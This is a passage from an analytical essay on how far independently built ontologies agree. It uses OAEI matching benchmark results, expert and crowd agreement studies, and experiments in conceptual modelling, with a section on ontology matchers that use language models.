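Dragisic and colleagues also give a total of 1,516. The percentages are upper limits for this reference because a few classes appear in more than one pair. For example, the reference equates the human class "Myocardium" with both "myocardium" and "heart myocardium" in the mouse ontology, although the mouse ontology lists the second as a subclass of the first.

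The baseline's 943 correct pairs cover 34% of the mouse classes and 29% of the human ones. The other 573 pairs in the reference match classes with different names. For example, "cervical vertebra 2" in the mouse ontology corresponds to "Axis of the Vertebra" in the human one, and "spinal ganglion" to "Dorsal Root Ganglion". These pairs are more interesting evidence of convergence because nobody could have produced them just by reusing a label. But anatomists who prefer different names may still have learned the same divisions from the same textbooks.

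The best matcher, Matcha, combines several matching algorithms with background knowledge from other biomedical ontologies. It proposed 1,485 pairs, of which about 1,412 were correct, and missed about 100, for an F-measure of 0.941. It found 82% of the pairs with different names.

### Harmonised ontologies and different species

The two anatomies are not fully independent. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2025), the organisers' description of the task, attributes the large number of easy matches to "manual harmonization of the ontologies". We can compare the benchmark with earlier versions to see how much difference the harmonization made.

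Bodenreider, Hayamizu and colleagues (2005), in *Of mice and men*, matched the two anatomies when each had about 2,500 concepts. An automatic method found 715 pairs and a manual one found 781, with 639 in common, for a total of 857 different pairs. According to Dragisic and colleagues, domain experts then checked the results of this first stage and were left with 830. On those figures, about a third of the concepts in each anatomy had a match in the other.

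Curators later studied the differences, then harmonised and extended the ontologies. The first OAEI reference, in 2007, had 1,544 pairs, an increase of 714. The mouse ontology gained only 340 classes, growing from the 2,404 concepts that *Alignment of Multiple Ontologies of Anatomy* (2005) reports to 2,744. Some of the new pairs probably join classes that already existed but that curators had overlooked in 2005. Others probably exist because curators added or revised classes to make the two ontologies correspond. Only the first group is evidence of independent agreement, and the totals don't show how large it is. A reasonable estimate of the overlap before curators harmonised the ontologies is between a third and a half.

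The curators also updated the matches as both ontologies grew, as Hayamizu, de Coronado and colleagues (2012) describe in *The mouse-human anatomy ontology mapping project*.

Differences between the species lower coverage. Mice have tails, whiskers and mammary glands in the groin, so a good ontology of human anatomy should have no equivalent for some mouse classes, and coverage would fall short of 100% even if both teams followed exactly the same principles. Other gaps arise because anatomists have studied people more closely than mice. *Bridging mouse and human anatomies* counts 3,257 entries in the 2017 version of the mouse ontology and 7,800 in the *Terminologia Anatomica*, a standard list of human anatomical terms. The list of differences between the species can also change. Anatomists used to think that a hole near the elbow end of the upper arm bone distinguished mice from humans, but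 some people have it too.

To separate out the effect of species, someone would have to check at least 1,228 unmatched mouse classes and 1,788 unmatched human ones. The effect may be fairly small, because the curators who compared the two ontologies traced most of the differences to design decisions about how to arrange the hierarchy, which structures to include and how finely to divide them. If they were right, much of the missing coverage reflects those decisions rather than anatomical differences between mice and humans.

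### Conferences and archaeology

The conference track uses seven of the sixteen OntoFarm ontologies of conference organisation and matches each with every other, which makes 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 tasks. The scores are much lower than for anatomy:

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy: identical names | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 |
| Anatomy: best matcher (Matcha) | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
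| Conference: identical names | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Conference: best matcher (ALIN) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The conference scores are, if anything, generous. Where a matcher attaches confidences to its proposals, the organisers choose the cut-off that gives it the best average F-measure (OAEI, *Details for the crisp reference alignment evaluation for the Conference track*, 2025). The scores cover properties, which are relations such as "writes", as well as classes.

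Names are a much poorer guide in the conference ontologies, where about a quarter of the identically named pairs are wrong, compared with about 3 in 1,000 in anatomy. Many of the wrong pairs are presumably false friends, like Ana's and Ben's two classes called "Paper". Some may count as wrong only because the organisers removed certain pairs from the reference to preserve conservativity, the principle that aligning two ontologies should not create new subclass relations within either one. ALIN's F-measure is 0.68 on an older reference without that correction, rather than 0.65. People also disagree about some of the pairs.

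We can't work out coverage from these scores without the number of reference pairs in each task, which the digital humanities track does provide. This track has eight pairs of vocabularies that different organisations drew up for archaeology, cultural history and digital research methods, with a manually compiled reference for each pair. The two vocabularies that overlap most are both for cultural history and have about 270 and 200 terms. They have 53 equivalences, which cover about 20% of the larger vocabulary and 27% of the smaller. Across all eight pairs, coverage of the smaller vocabulary runs from 9% to 27%.

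That is well below the figure for anatomy, as Boyd might expect for subjects whose categories depend more on people's purposes and conventions. But the vocabularies also differ in scope. One is a branch of about 70 terms from a thesaurus of some 60,000, and the missing equivalents may be in another branch, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Diseases, body parts and the effect of pruning

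Bio-ML, the biomedical track, uses much larger ontologies. It takes its reference alignments from Mondo and UMLS, two projects that integrate medical vocabularies. Two of its five tasks concern diseases in general. One matches the NCI Thesaurus with the Disease Ontology, and the other matches OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, with ORDO, an ontology of rare diseases. A third task matches body parts in SNOMED, a vocabulary for health records, with those in the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA). The fourth concerns drugs, and the fifth concerns tumours.

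The organisers prune the ontologies before releasing them, so coverage depends on whether we divide by the full or the pruned size. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues list the full sizes, and *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of the pruned versions that matchers receive. The table gives coverage of the first ontology, coverage of the second, and the best F-measure among matchers that had no example pairs to learn from.

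| Task | Reference pairs | Coverage, full ontologies | Coverage, released versions | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI Thesaurus and Disease Ontology | 4,684 | 3% and 37% | 29% and 55% | 0.908 |
| OMIM and ORDO | 3,721 | 8% and 25% | 39% and 40% | 0.715 |
| SNOMED and FMA, body parts | 7,256 | 2% and 7% | 21% and 8% | 0.790 |

Neither set of coverage figures measures convergence fairly. The full NCI Thesaurus has more than 140,000 classes, including drugs, genes and much else that the Disease Ontology was never meant to contain, so 3% is far too low. Pruning can inflate coverage by removing classes that have no equivalent. It cuts the Disease Ontology from 12,498 classes to 8,516, which raises its coverage from 37% to 55% with the same pairs. Restricting the task to diseases can't explain this cut, since that ontology covers only diseases. The released versions also contain some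 classes that the organisers put back to give matchers context but don't use in scoring, which lowers coverage.

An older track matched larger portions of SNOMED and the NCI Thesaurus, with 122,521 and 66,919 entries respectively. The reference had 18,844 matching pairs, equivalent to 15% of the SNOMED entries and 28% of the NCI entries. These figures may be too low because the reference omits any equivalence that the UMLS editors had not recorded.

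The table also confirms that a higher F-measure need not mean higher coverage. Matchers had higher F-measures on SNOMED and the FMA than on OMIM and ORDO, although a smaller share of the classes in SNOMED and the FMA had equivalents on either way of counting.

### What a low score can mean

A matcher can score badly because it is poor, because the reference alignment is flawed, or because the ontologies have little in common. Low overlap lowers the score only indirectly, since the reference contains only the equivalences that exist. When there are few true matches, false ones can make up more of what the matcher proposes. In the track on the circular economy, which deals with reuse and recycling, the scores imply that the reference has only 45 pairs, covering at most 21% of the 214 classes in the central ontology. LogMap found 91% of those pairs, but half of the matches it proposed were wrong.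 We should expect this combination of high recall and low precision when a competent matcher compares two ontologies that use similar words for different things.

Comparing matchers on the same task helps identify a weak one. On the tumour task in Bio-ML, matchers had F-measures from 0.211 to 0.782 without training pairs. They all used the same ontologies and reference, so the lowest score can't show how far the concepts diverge.

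Translation gives an even clearer test because it changes the words but keeps the classes and their hierarchies. The MultiFarm track contains the seven conference ontologies in English and twelve other languages, with references derived from the English ones. LogMap's F-measure is 0.68 on the English ontologies with the older reference, but it was 0.18 on the MultiFarm tasks used in 2025, which match ontologies in different languages. Its recall fell from 0.58 to 0.10. Much of LogMap's success in English therefore depends on shared words. The best matcher on the translated ontologies was designed for several languages and reached an F-measure of 0.44.

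The organisers also let some matchers query a simulated expert with access to the reference alignment. When the expert made no mistakes, LogMap's precision on anatomy rose from 0.916 to 0.988, but its recall stayed at 0.846 because it had not included the missing pairs as candidates and so never queried the expert about them.

None of these tests can reveal a gap in the reference, because they all treat it as correct. A pair that many matchers propose but the reference omits is a better clue. Dragisic and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2016 matchers equated the mouse class "intercostales internus" with the human class "Internal Intercostal Muscle" 54 times, and the organisers counted it as an error each time. The two names almost certainly refer to the same muscle. But popular proposals can also be wrong. Matchers equated the two classes called "capillary" 87 times, although the human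 class is broader and the mouse class corresponds to a separate human class, "Blood Capillary". Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to examine each case.

For anatomy, the reference seems to have only small gaps. Dragisic and colleagues identified 62 pairs that the reference omits but that Uberon, a multi-species anatomy ontology, links to the same concept. If experts accepted all 62, coverage of the mouse ontology would rise only from 55% to about 58%. Most of the unmatched classes therefore probably lack an exact equivalent. Some will have a broader, narrower or more complicated counterpart, which other OAEI tracks test separately.

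Many pairs of ontologies have no reference set of correct matches. In 2006 the anatomy track used the FMA and another large medical ontology, and four matching programs together proposed more than 8,000 matches. OAEI's *Results for the Anatomy Task* explains that the organisers had no reference to check these against, and that the size of the ontologies and the expertise required made it impractical to create one. Without a reference, we can count the matches that programs propose, but we can't measure how much the ontologies actually overlap.

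### Matchers based on language models

Language models can recognize many synonyms and judge a class by its description, so they might find equivalences that older matchers miss. Two matchers in the 2025 OAEI campaign used language models in different ways. The developers of both ran their own systems for the anatomy track and submitted the output (OAEI, 2025).

Agent-OM uses a language model throughout the matching process. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, report using GPT-4o for anatomy and the conference ontologies. On anatomy, Agent-OM scored an F-measure of 0.920, second to Matcha. On the conference ontologies it scored 0.61, below ALIN and below LogMap, which scored 0.64 without a language model. For the much larger Bio-ML ontologies the developers used Llama 3 8B, a small free model. Agent-OM then scored 0.753 on the NCI Thesaurus and the Disease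 Ontology, and 0.211 on tumours, the lowest score on that task.

Qiang and colleagues attribute some of their low scores in the campaign to pairs missing from the references. These omissions can't explain most of the shortfall on tumours, because the best matcher, LogMapLLM, scored 0.782 against the same reference. LogMapLLM also uses a language model, but only to judge proposed matches.

LogMapLLM runs LogMap, then uses a language model to judge the pairs that LogMap marks as uncertain. Lushnei and colleagues tested several models and ways of phrasing the question. They got the best results by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the names of the two classes, their synonyms and a broader category for each, and asking whether the classes meant the same thing. For mouse and human anatomy, LogMap marked 259 pairs as uncertain, 165 of which were correct. The model accepted 95% of the correct pairs and rejected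 74% of the wrong ones. This raised LogMap's precision from 0.915 to 0.963 and lowered its recall from 0.848 to 0.842.

Across nine anatomy and biomedical tasks, the referee raised the average F-measure only from 0.737 to 0.749. On most tasks it helped about as much as a simulated expert who answered 20% of questions wrongly. The gain was small partly because the referee can judge only the pairs it receives, which exclude much of what LogMap misses. LogMapLLM still came second overall among ten participants in the official Bio-ML results.

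The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do considerably better. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a performance plateau on the long-running tasks in the 2025 campaign, and Matcha's score on anatomy was the same as the year before.

Language models also raise a new problem of independence, since they may have been trained on the public reference alignments. Lushnei and colleagues checked for this on the NCI Thesaurus and the Disease Ontology by giving a model only the identification codes of two classes and asking whether the classes were equivalent. The model did no better than guessing, so it had probably not memorised the alignments as pairs of codes. But a model that fails this test could still have learned from medical websites, or from Mondo itself, that two disease names mean the same thing. Its answer would then partly repeat an earlier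 human decision instead of being an independent judgement that the concepts match.

Qiang and colleagues propose using these models to search for pairs that the reference alignments have missed, which may be the models' most valuable use in measuring convergence. Experts would still have to check the suggestions, but each one they accepted would correct the coverage figure.

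## Do people agree on which concepts match?

Coverage figures depend on people deciding which classes are equivalent, and people often disagree. The organisers built the first reference alignment for the conference ontologies in 2008 from the majority opinion of three evaluators, and recorded every pair in it as certain. When thirteen other experts judged 168 pairs that had given matchers trouble, they all agreed on only 9.

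People may disagree about whether two concepts match because they have different concepts, use different words for the same concept, or have different standards for calling two things the same. Only the first reason shows that their conceptual schemes diverge.

### Thirteen experts and 168 disputed pairs

Cheatham and Hitzler (2014), in *Conference v2.0*, tested whether experts agreed with the official reference. They started with 757 pairs, consisting of the reference and everything that any matcher had proposed in the 2013 OAEI campaign, but the experts declined to judge so many. They then kept only the reference pairs missed by at least one of the 15 matchers that had beaten a simple comparison of spellings, which left 168. For each pair, the experts saw both names, along with any related axioms in plain English, and said whether the two meant the same thing.

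A majority of the thirteen experts accepted 106 of the pairs as matches, and the vote was seven to six on 40 pairs. All nine unanimous decisions were acceptances, and six of those were for pairs with identical or nearly identical names, such as "CoffeeBreak" and "Coffee break". Eleven experts accepted "WelcomeTalk" and "Welcome address", nine accepted "SocialEvent" and "Social program", and only five accepted "Attendee" and "Delegate".

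This sample makes the experts look more divided than they would be over the whole benchmark. Cheatham and Hitzler did not ask about the other 141 pairs in the reference, because these were simple spelling matches that all 15 matchers had found. They assumed that the experts would have accepted all 141 and added no others. On that assumption, the majority's verdict has perfect precision and a recall of (106 + 141) / 309, or 0.80, against the official reference, which gives an F-measure of 0.89. Individual experts had F-measures between 0.78 and 0.95, and the best matcher of 2013 had 0.74.

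If the scores for single experts rest on the same assumption, they depend only on how many pairs each person accepted. The strictest expert, with an F-measure of 0.78, would have accepted about 57 of the 168 disputed pairs (a third), and the most lenient, with 0.95, about 139 (more than four-fifths). If the experts had differed only over what particular words meant, their differences should have largely cancelled out over so many pairs. Such a large gap suggests that they also had different standards for calling two concepts the same.

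### Asking a crowd instead

Cheatham and Hitzler put the same questions to 40 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks, and required no qualifications. The crowd's recall against the official reference was 0.81, and the experts' was 0.80. The crowd was also divided over much the same pairs as the experts. Ten of the workers agreed with the experts on at least eight of the nine unanimous pairs, but they did no better on the disputed pairs than ten workers picked at random.

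The experts therefore seem to have relied mostly on the ordinary English they shared with the crowd, and very little on their knowledge of ontologies or conferences. Specialist subjects may be different. Cheatham and Hitzler point out that biomedical terms leave less room for interpretation, and that a Stanford group had to screen its crowd workers to get good results on biomedical ontologies.

Matchers built on language models now propose many pairs that the references lack, more than experts can easily check. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Crowd-OM*, describe a system that asks online volunteers to judge these pairs and gives more weight to volunteers who do well on test questions. The system draws its correct test pairs from those that both the matcher and the existing reference include, so volunteers who disagree with that consensus have less influence. This might produce a cleaner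 reference, but it would also hide some of the disagreement that a study of convergence needs to measure. Qiang and colleagues evaluated the system with 100 simulated volunteers, so their results are not new evidence of how far people agree.

### Different standards for "the same"

In *Let's Agree to Disagree*, Tordai, van Ossenbruggen and colleagues (2011) ran three experiments, each with five raters. The raters classified pairs of concepts as exact matches, close matches, broader, narrower, related or unrelated, or said they were not sure, and explained their decisions aloud. One experiment paired concepts from an art and architecture thesaurus with concepts of the same name in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. The other two paired concepts from two Dutch library vocabularies, first with matching names and then with different names.

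In the WordNet experiment, two raters chose the same category 69% of the time. They would sometimes have done so by luck, so researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Given how often the raters used each category, chance alone would produce agreement of about 29%:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.69 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.56

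Tordai and colleagues also calculated agreement on the simpler question of whether a pair was equivalent, counting both exact and close matches as equivalent.

| Pairs | Agreement, seven categories | Kappa | Agreement, equivalent or not | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art thesaurus and WordNet, same names | 69% | 0.56 | 84% | 0.67 |
| Library vocabularies, different names | 72% | 0.61 | 94% | 0.71 |
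| Library vocabularies, same names | 85% | 0.47 | 95% | 0.51 |

The last row has the highest agreement and the lowest kappa because raters chose "exact match" in 85% of those judgements. People who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance.

Most disagreements were mild. About a quarter were over whether two concepts were related or unrelated, and a fifth were over whether a match was exact or close. In fewer than 3%, one person chose "exact" and another chose "unrelated", usually because someone had made a mistake.

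Clearer instructions removed only some of the disagreement. The WordNet experiment repeated an earlier one with better guidelines and five raters instead of three. Kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56 for the seven categories but stayed at 0.67 for equivalence.

Some raters made up their own rules. One consistently treated two concepts as unrelated unless they were equally specialised, although the guidelines contained no such rule. The raters also imagined different uses for their work, because nobody had told them what the alignment was for. Those with a background in thesauri thought about merging the two vocabularies, while others thought about labelling documents. As Dupré would expect, people with different purposes judged the matches differently. Eom, Dickinson and Katz (2012), in *Using semi-experts to derive judgments on word sense alignment*, met a similar difficulty when they asked people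 to match word senses across two dictionaries. Their results depended heavily on how they treated senses that were related but not identical.

Cheatham and Hitzler do not see this lack of consensus as a fault. They suggest that the share of people who accept a match partly reflects how many situations it makes sense in. For example, "Attendee" and "Delegate" may be interchangeable on an academic conference's website, but not at a political party's conference, where only some of the people attending are delegates with a vote.

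Raters can also disagree because they know different facts. Tordai and colleagues asked raters to compare the drug dapsone, which the study's vocabulary listed under anti-epileptic drugs, with the disease leprosy. Some saw no connection. Others looked dapsone up on Wikipedia, learned that it treats leprosy, and called the two related. The raters who saw no connection didn't know this fact, but they may have had the same concepts of the drug and the disease as the others.

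### Different words for one concept

The raters in these studies started with names that somebody else had chosen, but people who choose their own names seldom pick the same ones. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues recorded the words that people spontaneously used for objects in five subject areas (*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, 1987). In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A 1983 paper by the same team, which Patrick Durusau quotes on the blog *Another Word For It*, puts the figure at 10 to 20 percent for items that included recipes for main courses.

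All the participants were naming the same objects, so these figures measure differences in vocabulary, not in how people divide up the world. One cook may file a recipe under "stew" and another under "casserole", though both recognise the same dish. A program that knew only its designer's word for each object would fail on more than four out of five first attempts, and a matcher that compares only names has much the same problem. Two ontologies that share most of their names probably have a common source, because we would expect far fewer identical labels if their authors had named things independently, even for identical concepts.

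### Different concepts behind one word

People can miss a difference between two concepts that share a name. Tordai and colleagues' raters compared two entries for "mantel". The art thesaurus defines mantels as decorative frames around fireplace openings, while WordNet defines a mantel as a shelf that projects from the wall above a fireplace. Three raters called the concepts an exact match, one called the frame the broader concept, and one called the two merely related. The definitions literally describe different objects, so the three who chose an exact match presumably relied on the shared name or on their own idea of a mantel.

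Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in one population. They assigned each of 1,799 Americans one of ten animals or one of ten politicians and asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time. The paper reports 50% agreement between different people, which is hard to interpret because two people answering at random would also agree on half of such questions.

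The more informative analysis sorted people with similar answers into groups, adding a group only when the differences were too large to be explained by people answering inconsistently. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician, with about 100 people answering about each one. The chance that two randomly chosen people fell into the same group was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. Participants typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did.

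In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

These groups may not correspond to different concepts in the sense that matters for ontologies. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful could still share the concept of a seal, much as Shea's layperson and doctor share the concept of arthritis. In that case, their classes would be equivalent. They might also differ over what counts as graceful, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows that people relate the same items to one another in different ways, but not that they disagree about what falls under each concept.

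### Several modellers and one brief

The best test of convergence would be to give several people the same brief, keep them apart, and compare the schemes they write. Few researchers have done anything like this. Hadar and Soffer came closest in *Variations in Conceptual Modeling* (2006). They noted that earlier experiments had mainly tested how well people understood existing models and had not looked at variation in the models people create.

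Researchers gave 15 software developers at one company a paragraph about university course registration and asked each to draw a diagram of the classes involved and the relations between them. They did the same with 14 developers at another company, using a paragraph about a stockbroking firm. From each company, they discarded diagrams with errors and kept 11 that they judged adequate.

Their counts imply that all 11 university models had classes for students, courses and course groups, which are separate offerings of the same course. This is only weak evidence of convergence, since the brief mentions all three by name. The developers differed on matters that the brief left open:

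- Eight added a general class of users that covered both students and professors, and three did not.
- Three made the registration form a class. The other eight represented registration as a direct link between a student and a course group. One of them explained that the form exists only briefly, to make that connection.
- Four treated a course group as a part that depends on its course, three as a part in a looser sense, and four as something merely linked to the course.
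- Four made students part of a course group, three made course groups part of a student, and four used a plain link.

On each of the last two questions, only 15 of the 55 pairs of developers (27%) would agree, slightly less than we would expect if they had chosen at random among three options. Hadar and Soffer picked these examples to illustrate variation, so the rate for whole models must be higher. Still, the developers agreed on the main classes but disagreed on relations, even though they had similar training, read the same text and used the same notation. Hadar and Soffer treated differences in naming separately. For instance, two developers wrote "Person" where others wrote "User", but gave the class much the same role.

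Experts can disagree about how to classify things even when they are given the classes. In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) asked eight contributors to the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which contains only the most general categories, to place 46 everyday things connected with travel under its classes. Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.52. On average, 69% of them chose the most popular class for each thing, and 51% chose the class the researchers had intended.

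All eight experts agreed with the authors on ten of the things. For example, they all classed a person as an object, a tourist as a role and drinking a beer as a process. On nine others, no expert chose the authors' class, and seven of those involved regions of space or of space and time. The authors classed a vacation location as a spatial region, for instance, while most of the experts called it a site. Vague descriptions may account for part of the disagreement, and so may tiredness, since agreement fell towards the end of a long survey. But BFO's own contributors, who should understand its categories better than almost anyone, still did not apply them consistently.

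Reviewers agree far more when they can see somebody else's answer. To build the benchmark in *CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one annotator worked out which classes and axioms an ontology would need to answer each of 118 questions, and two experts checked the results. They accepted 101 (86%) without change. None of the 17 revisions concerned the two simplest ontologies. The experts could see the annotator's work, so the 86% probably overstates how far three people working separately would have agreed.

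### Two people as the yardstick

We should compare the agreement between two conceptual schemes with the agreement between two people who share a language and a profession, because comparing it with 100% exaggerates the divergence. The spread of votes in Cheatham and Hitzler's study implies that two of their experts picked at random would agree on about 61% of the disputed pairs. If both accepted all the easy pairs, they would agree on about 79% of the whole reference.

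Disagreement of this size can change a coverage figure considerably. Suppose the official reference for two conference ontologies gave a coverage of 50%. Keeping only the share of pairs that most of the thirteen experts accepted would lower it to about 40%. The strictest expert's judgements would lower it to about 32%, and the most lenient expert's to about 45%. No expert's judgements could raise it, because Cheatham and Hitzler asked only about pairs already in the reference. Figures for anatomy are probably more stable, if biomedical terms are as precise as Cheatham and Hitzler think.

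The comparison has to use the same task and measure. Furnas and colleagues' figure of less than 20% concerns names, so comparing it with the coverage of two ontologies would be misleading. A fairer comparison would use the coverage between two ontologies that colleagues wrote separately from one brief. If those colleagues reached 60%, and two ontologies with unrelated origins reached 45%, the second pair would fall 55 percentage points short of full coverage. Separate origins would account for 15 of those points, and ordinary variation between any two modellers for the other 40. Hadar and Soffer did not calculate coverage, but repeating their experiment with a less detailed brief would supply the figure for colleagues.

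## How do schemes differ when their concepts do not match?

A class with no equivalent in another ontology may still be broader or narrower than a class there, overlap with one, or correspond to a combination of classes. Coverage counts all of these as failures to match, so it can make two conceptual schemes look further apart than they are. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues list 329 equivalences and 55,573 overlaps between eClass and UNSPSC, two large product classifications. Coverage can also make schemes look closer than they are, because classes with similar names but different meanings may be counted as equivalent.

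### Different fineness

Two schemes may divide a subject along the same lines but in different detail. Brick, an ontology for managing buildings, has separate classes for offices, kitchens and storage rooms. SAREF4BLDG, a European standard, puts them all under one class, building space. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, connected both ontologies to the Information Exchange Standard (IES), a vocabulary for sharing data across the British government. A reasoner, a program that works out what a set of axioms implies, then derived the links between Brick's room classes and building space without anyone writing them by hand.

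People often treat two concepts as equivalent when one is narrower than the other. Rovai linked IES to twelve ontologies and had a program compare the classes above each linked pair in the two hierarchies. If the second class falls under every class that the first does, and under at least one more, the hierarchies support only the claim that the second is narrower. A human reviewer had already approved the 94 links, but the program weakened 35 of them (37%). It could compare only higher classes that were themselves linked, so it may have missed other links that should be weakened.

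Benchmarks give little idea of how often one scheme divides things more finely than another in practice. The benchmark in *AgentMap* tests equivalences and subclass links together, using three pairs of medical ontologies and one pair about food and lifestyle. Each test class has one correct partner and one correct relation. But the test classes all come from existing sets of equivalences, so the proportion of subclass links reflects how the researchers divided those sets.

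### Different principles of division

Schemes can also divide a subject on different principles. If one catalogue groups gloves by material and another by use, "rubber gloves" and "medical gloves" overlap, because some gloves are in both classes and others in only one. In 2025 the OAEI added a track called Beyond Equivalence for relations of this kind. Its largest tasks use four product classifications: eClass, developed by leading German companies; ETIM, for technical goods such as electrical equipment; GPC, for the retail trade; and UNSPSC, a United Nations code for purchasing.

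| Pair | Classes in each | Equivalent | Broader or narrower | Overlapping | Coverage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,877 and 5,565 | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 82% and 43% |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 1,151 and 30,707 | 255 | 1,627 | 17,738 | 22% and 1% |
| eClass and GPC | 3,459 and 1,210 | 251 | 1,630 | 11,014 | 7% and 21% |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 7,349 and 19,600 | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 4% and 2% |

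UNSPSC has about 27 times as many classes as GPC, but it does not simply subdivide GPC's classes. Where one class contains the other, GPC has the broader class in 1,377 cases and the narrower one in 250. Partial overlaps, where neither class contains the other, are more than ten times as common as either kind of containment.

The classifications probably differ largely because they serve different purposes. ETIM has 10,746 properties for describing products, such as technical features, because its users need to specify exactly what they want to buy. UNSPSC, which has only three properties, can sort purchases into groups but can't describe them in detail.

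The 55,573 overlaps between eClass and UNSPSC probably come from a smaller number of disagreements. The organisers do not explain how they obtained the overlaps, but the scoring method in OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* suggests how they might have. It represents each class by a set of lower-level classes in the other ontology, and can infer from such sets whether two classes are equivalent, nested or overlapping. If the organisers used a similar method, one difference could produce many overlaps. When two bottom-level classes share a product, every class above the first also shares that product with every class above the second. In two four-level hierarchies, one shared product could therefore create up to 16 overlapping pairs.

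The counts also don't measure how much each pair overlaps. Many pairs that almost match would be evidence against Wentworth, but many of these pairs may share only a few products.

The organisers list classes and properties separately but do not say whether the relations join only classes. This makes little difference for eClass and UNSPSC. eClass has 4,009 properties and UNSPSC has 3, which allows only 12,027 possible pairs of properties, so more than 43,000 of the overlaps must involve classes. ETIM and eClass both have thousands of properties, so their coverage figures are upper limits.

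ETIM and eClass did not reach their high coverage independently. ETIM International (2021) reports that the two organisations made a cooperation agreement in 2001, which aimed at lasting harmonisation and led to a mapping of every electrotechnical ETIM class to eClass. In 2019 they extended the agreement from Germany to other countries and set up a working group to consider aligning how they handle change requests, according to ETIM International. ETIM had 1,546 product classes in 2002, so its curators probably added many of the 2,877 in the benchmark after the agreement.

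About 43% of eClass's classes have an equivalent in ETIM, compared with 7% in GPC and 4% in UNSPSC. Scope accounts for some of the difference, since eClass and ETIM both specialise in technical goods and the organisers used a different portion of eClass for each comparison. But the organisations behind eClass and ETIM had also spent two decades working to harmonise them, and this pair has the highest agreement in the table.

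Matchers do very badly on these data. *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025* (Liu, Hansen and Grode, 2025) reports an F-measure of 0.0021 for eClass and UNSPSC, the best of any matcher. Liu and Hansen also helped to organise the track, as OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025) shows. Most of the other matchers propose almost only equivalences, which make up 329 of the 57,786 relations in the reference, so even a perfect list of equivalences would have a recall of 0.6% and an F-measure of about 0.011. For ETIM and eClass, a perfect list of equivalences would reach an F-measure of 0.78. MDMapper scored 0.44 there, and 97% of its proposals were correct.

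### One concept made from several

Sometimes a concept in one ontology has no single counterpart in another but can be put together from the classes and relations there. Suppose that Ana has a class for accepted papers, and that another organiser has only a class for papers and a record of the decision on each. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues give the correspondence for a case like this:

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance

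The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "there is at least one". An accepted paper is therefore anything that is a paper and has at least one decision that is an acceptance. Engineers call this a complex correspondence. The two organisers can pick out the same papers, although Ana's class would count as unmatched under the coverage measure.

Such cases are common when experts look for them. OAEI's *Complex track* (2026) uses three of the conference ontologies. Three experts wrote correspondences between them, and four experts assessed these until they reached a consensus on 78 simple correspondences and 79 complex ones. In GeoLink, an earth science data project, 48 of the 67 correspondences are complex, even though both ontologies come from the same project. Evidently, people who agree about a subject can still write it down in very different ways.

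Some ontologies contain complex correspondences by design. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of bodily abnormalities, has classes such as "decreased circulating cortisol level", which its curators define using terms from ontologies of chemicals, body parts and measurable traits. The track takes 15,627 such definitions from three ontologies. These definitions show that one vocabulary can express another's concepts, but they are not evidence of independent agreement, because the curators wrote them in the other vocabularies' terms.

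Matchers rarely find complex correspondences. In 2025 only Matcha, the best matcher on anatomy, attempted the conference task that people check by hand, and none of the complex correspondences it proposed was correct. The failure was partly technical, since some combined a class directly with a property, which the required file format does not allow.

Scores that give partial credit are higher. One method represents each definition as a graph and counts the changes needed to turn the matcher's version into the correct one. It also gives credit for simple matches. With this method, Matcha's F-measure was between 0.47 and 0.55 on the three biomedical tasks, and between 0.40 and 0.59 on versions of the conference ontologies that include example data. A second method, which compares definitions as trees, gave Matcha zero on all three conference pairs. CANARD, from the 2020 campaign, scored highest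 on those pairs, between 0.26 and 0.30.

We can learn little from these results about whether the concepts converge. A person can see that a paper with an acceptance decision is an accepted paper, but the programs failed to match the two. Automatic comparisons will therefore miss a good deal of agreement.

### False friends

Some pairs of concepts look equivalent but have different definitions. For example, LogMap wrongly equated the "event" classes in IES and the Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM), a British standard that underlies a planned network of digital models of buildings and infrastructure. An IES event, such as an arrest, can last for hours, but an HQDM event is instantaneous. The correct HQDM counterpart of an IES event is "activity".

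*Consistency Is Not Coherence*, an earlier paper by Rovai, tested whether the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B and a version of it with extra training on IES would avoid this mistake. The original model answered 6 of 12 matching questions correctly and the version with extra training answered 7, but both matched "event" with "event". The test was very short. The models are also small by current standards, so stronger ones may well do better.

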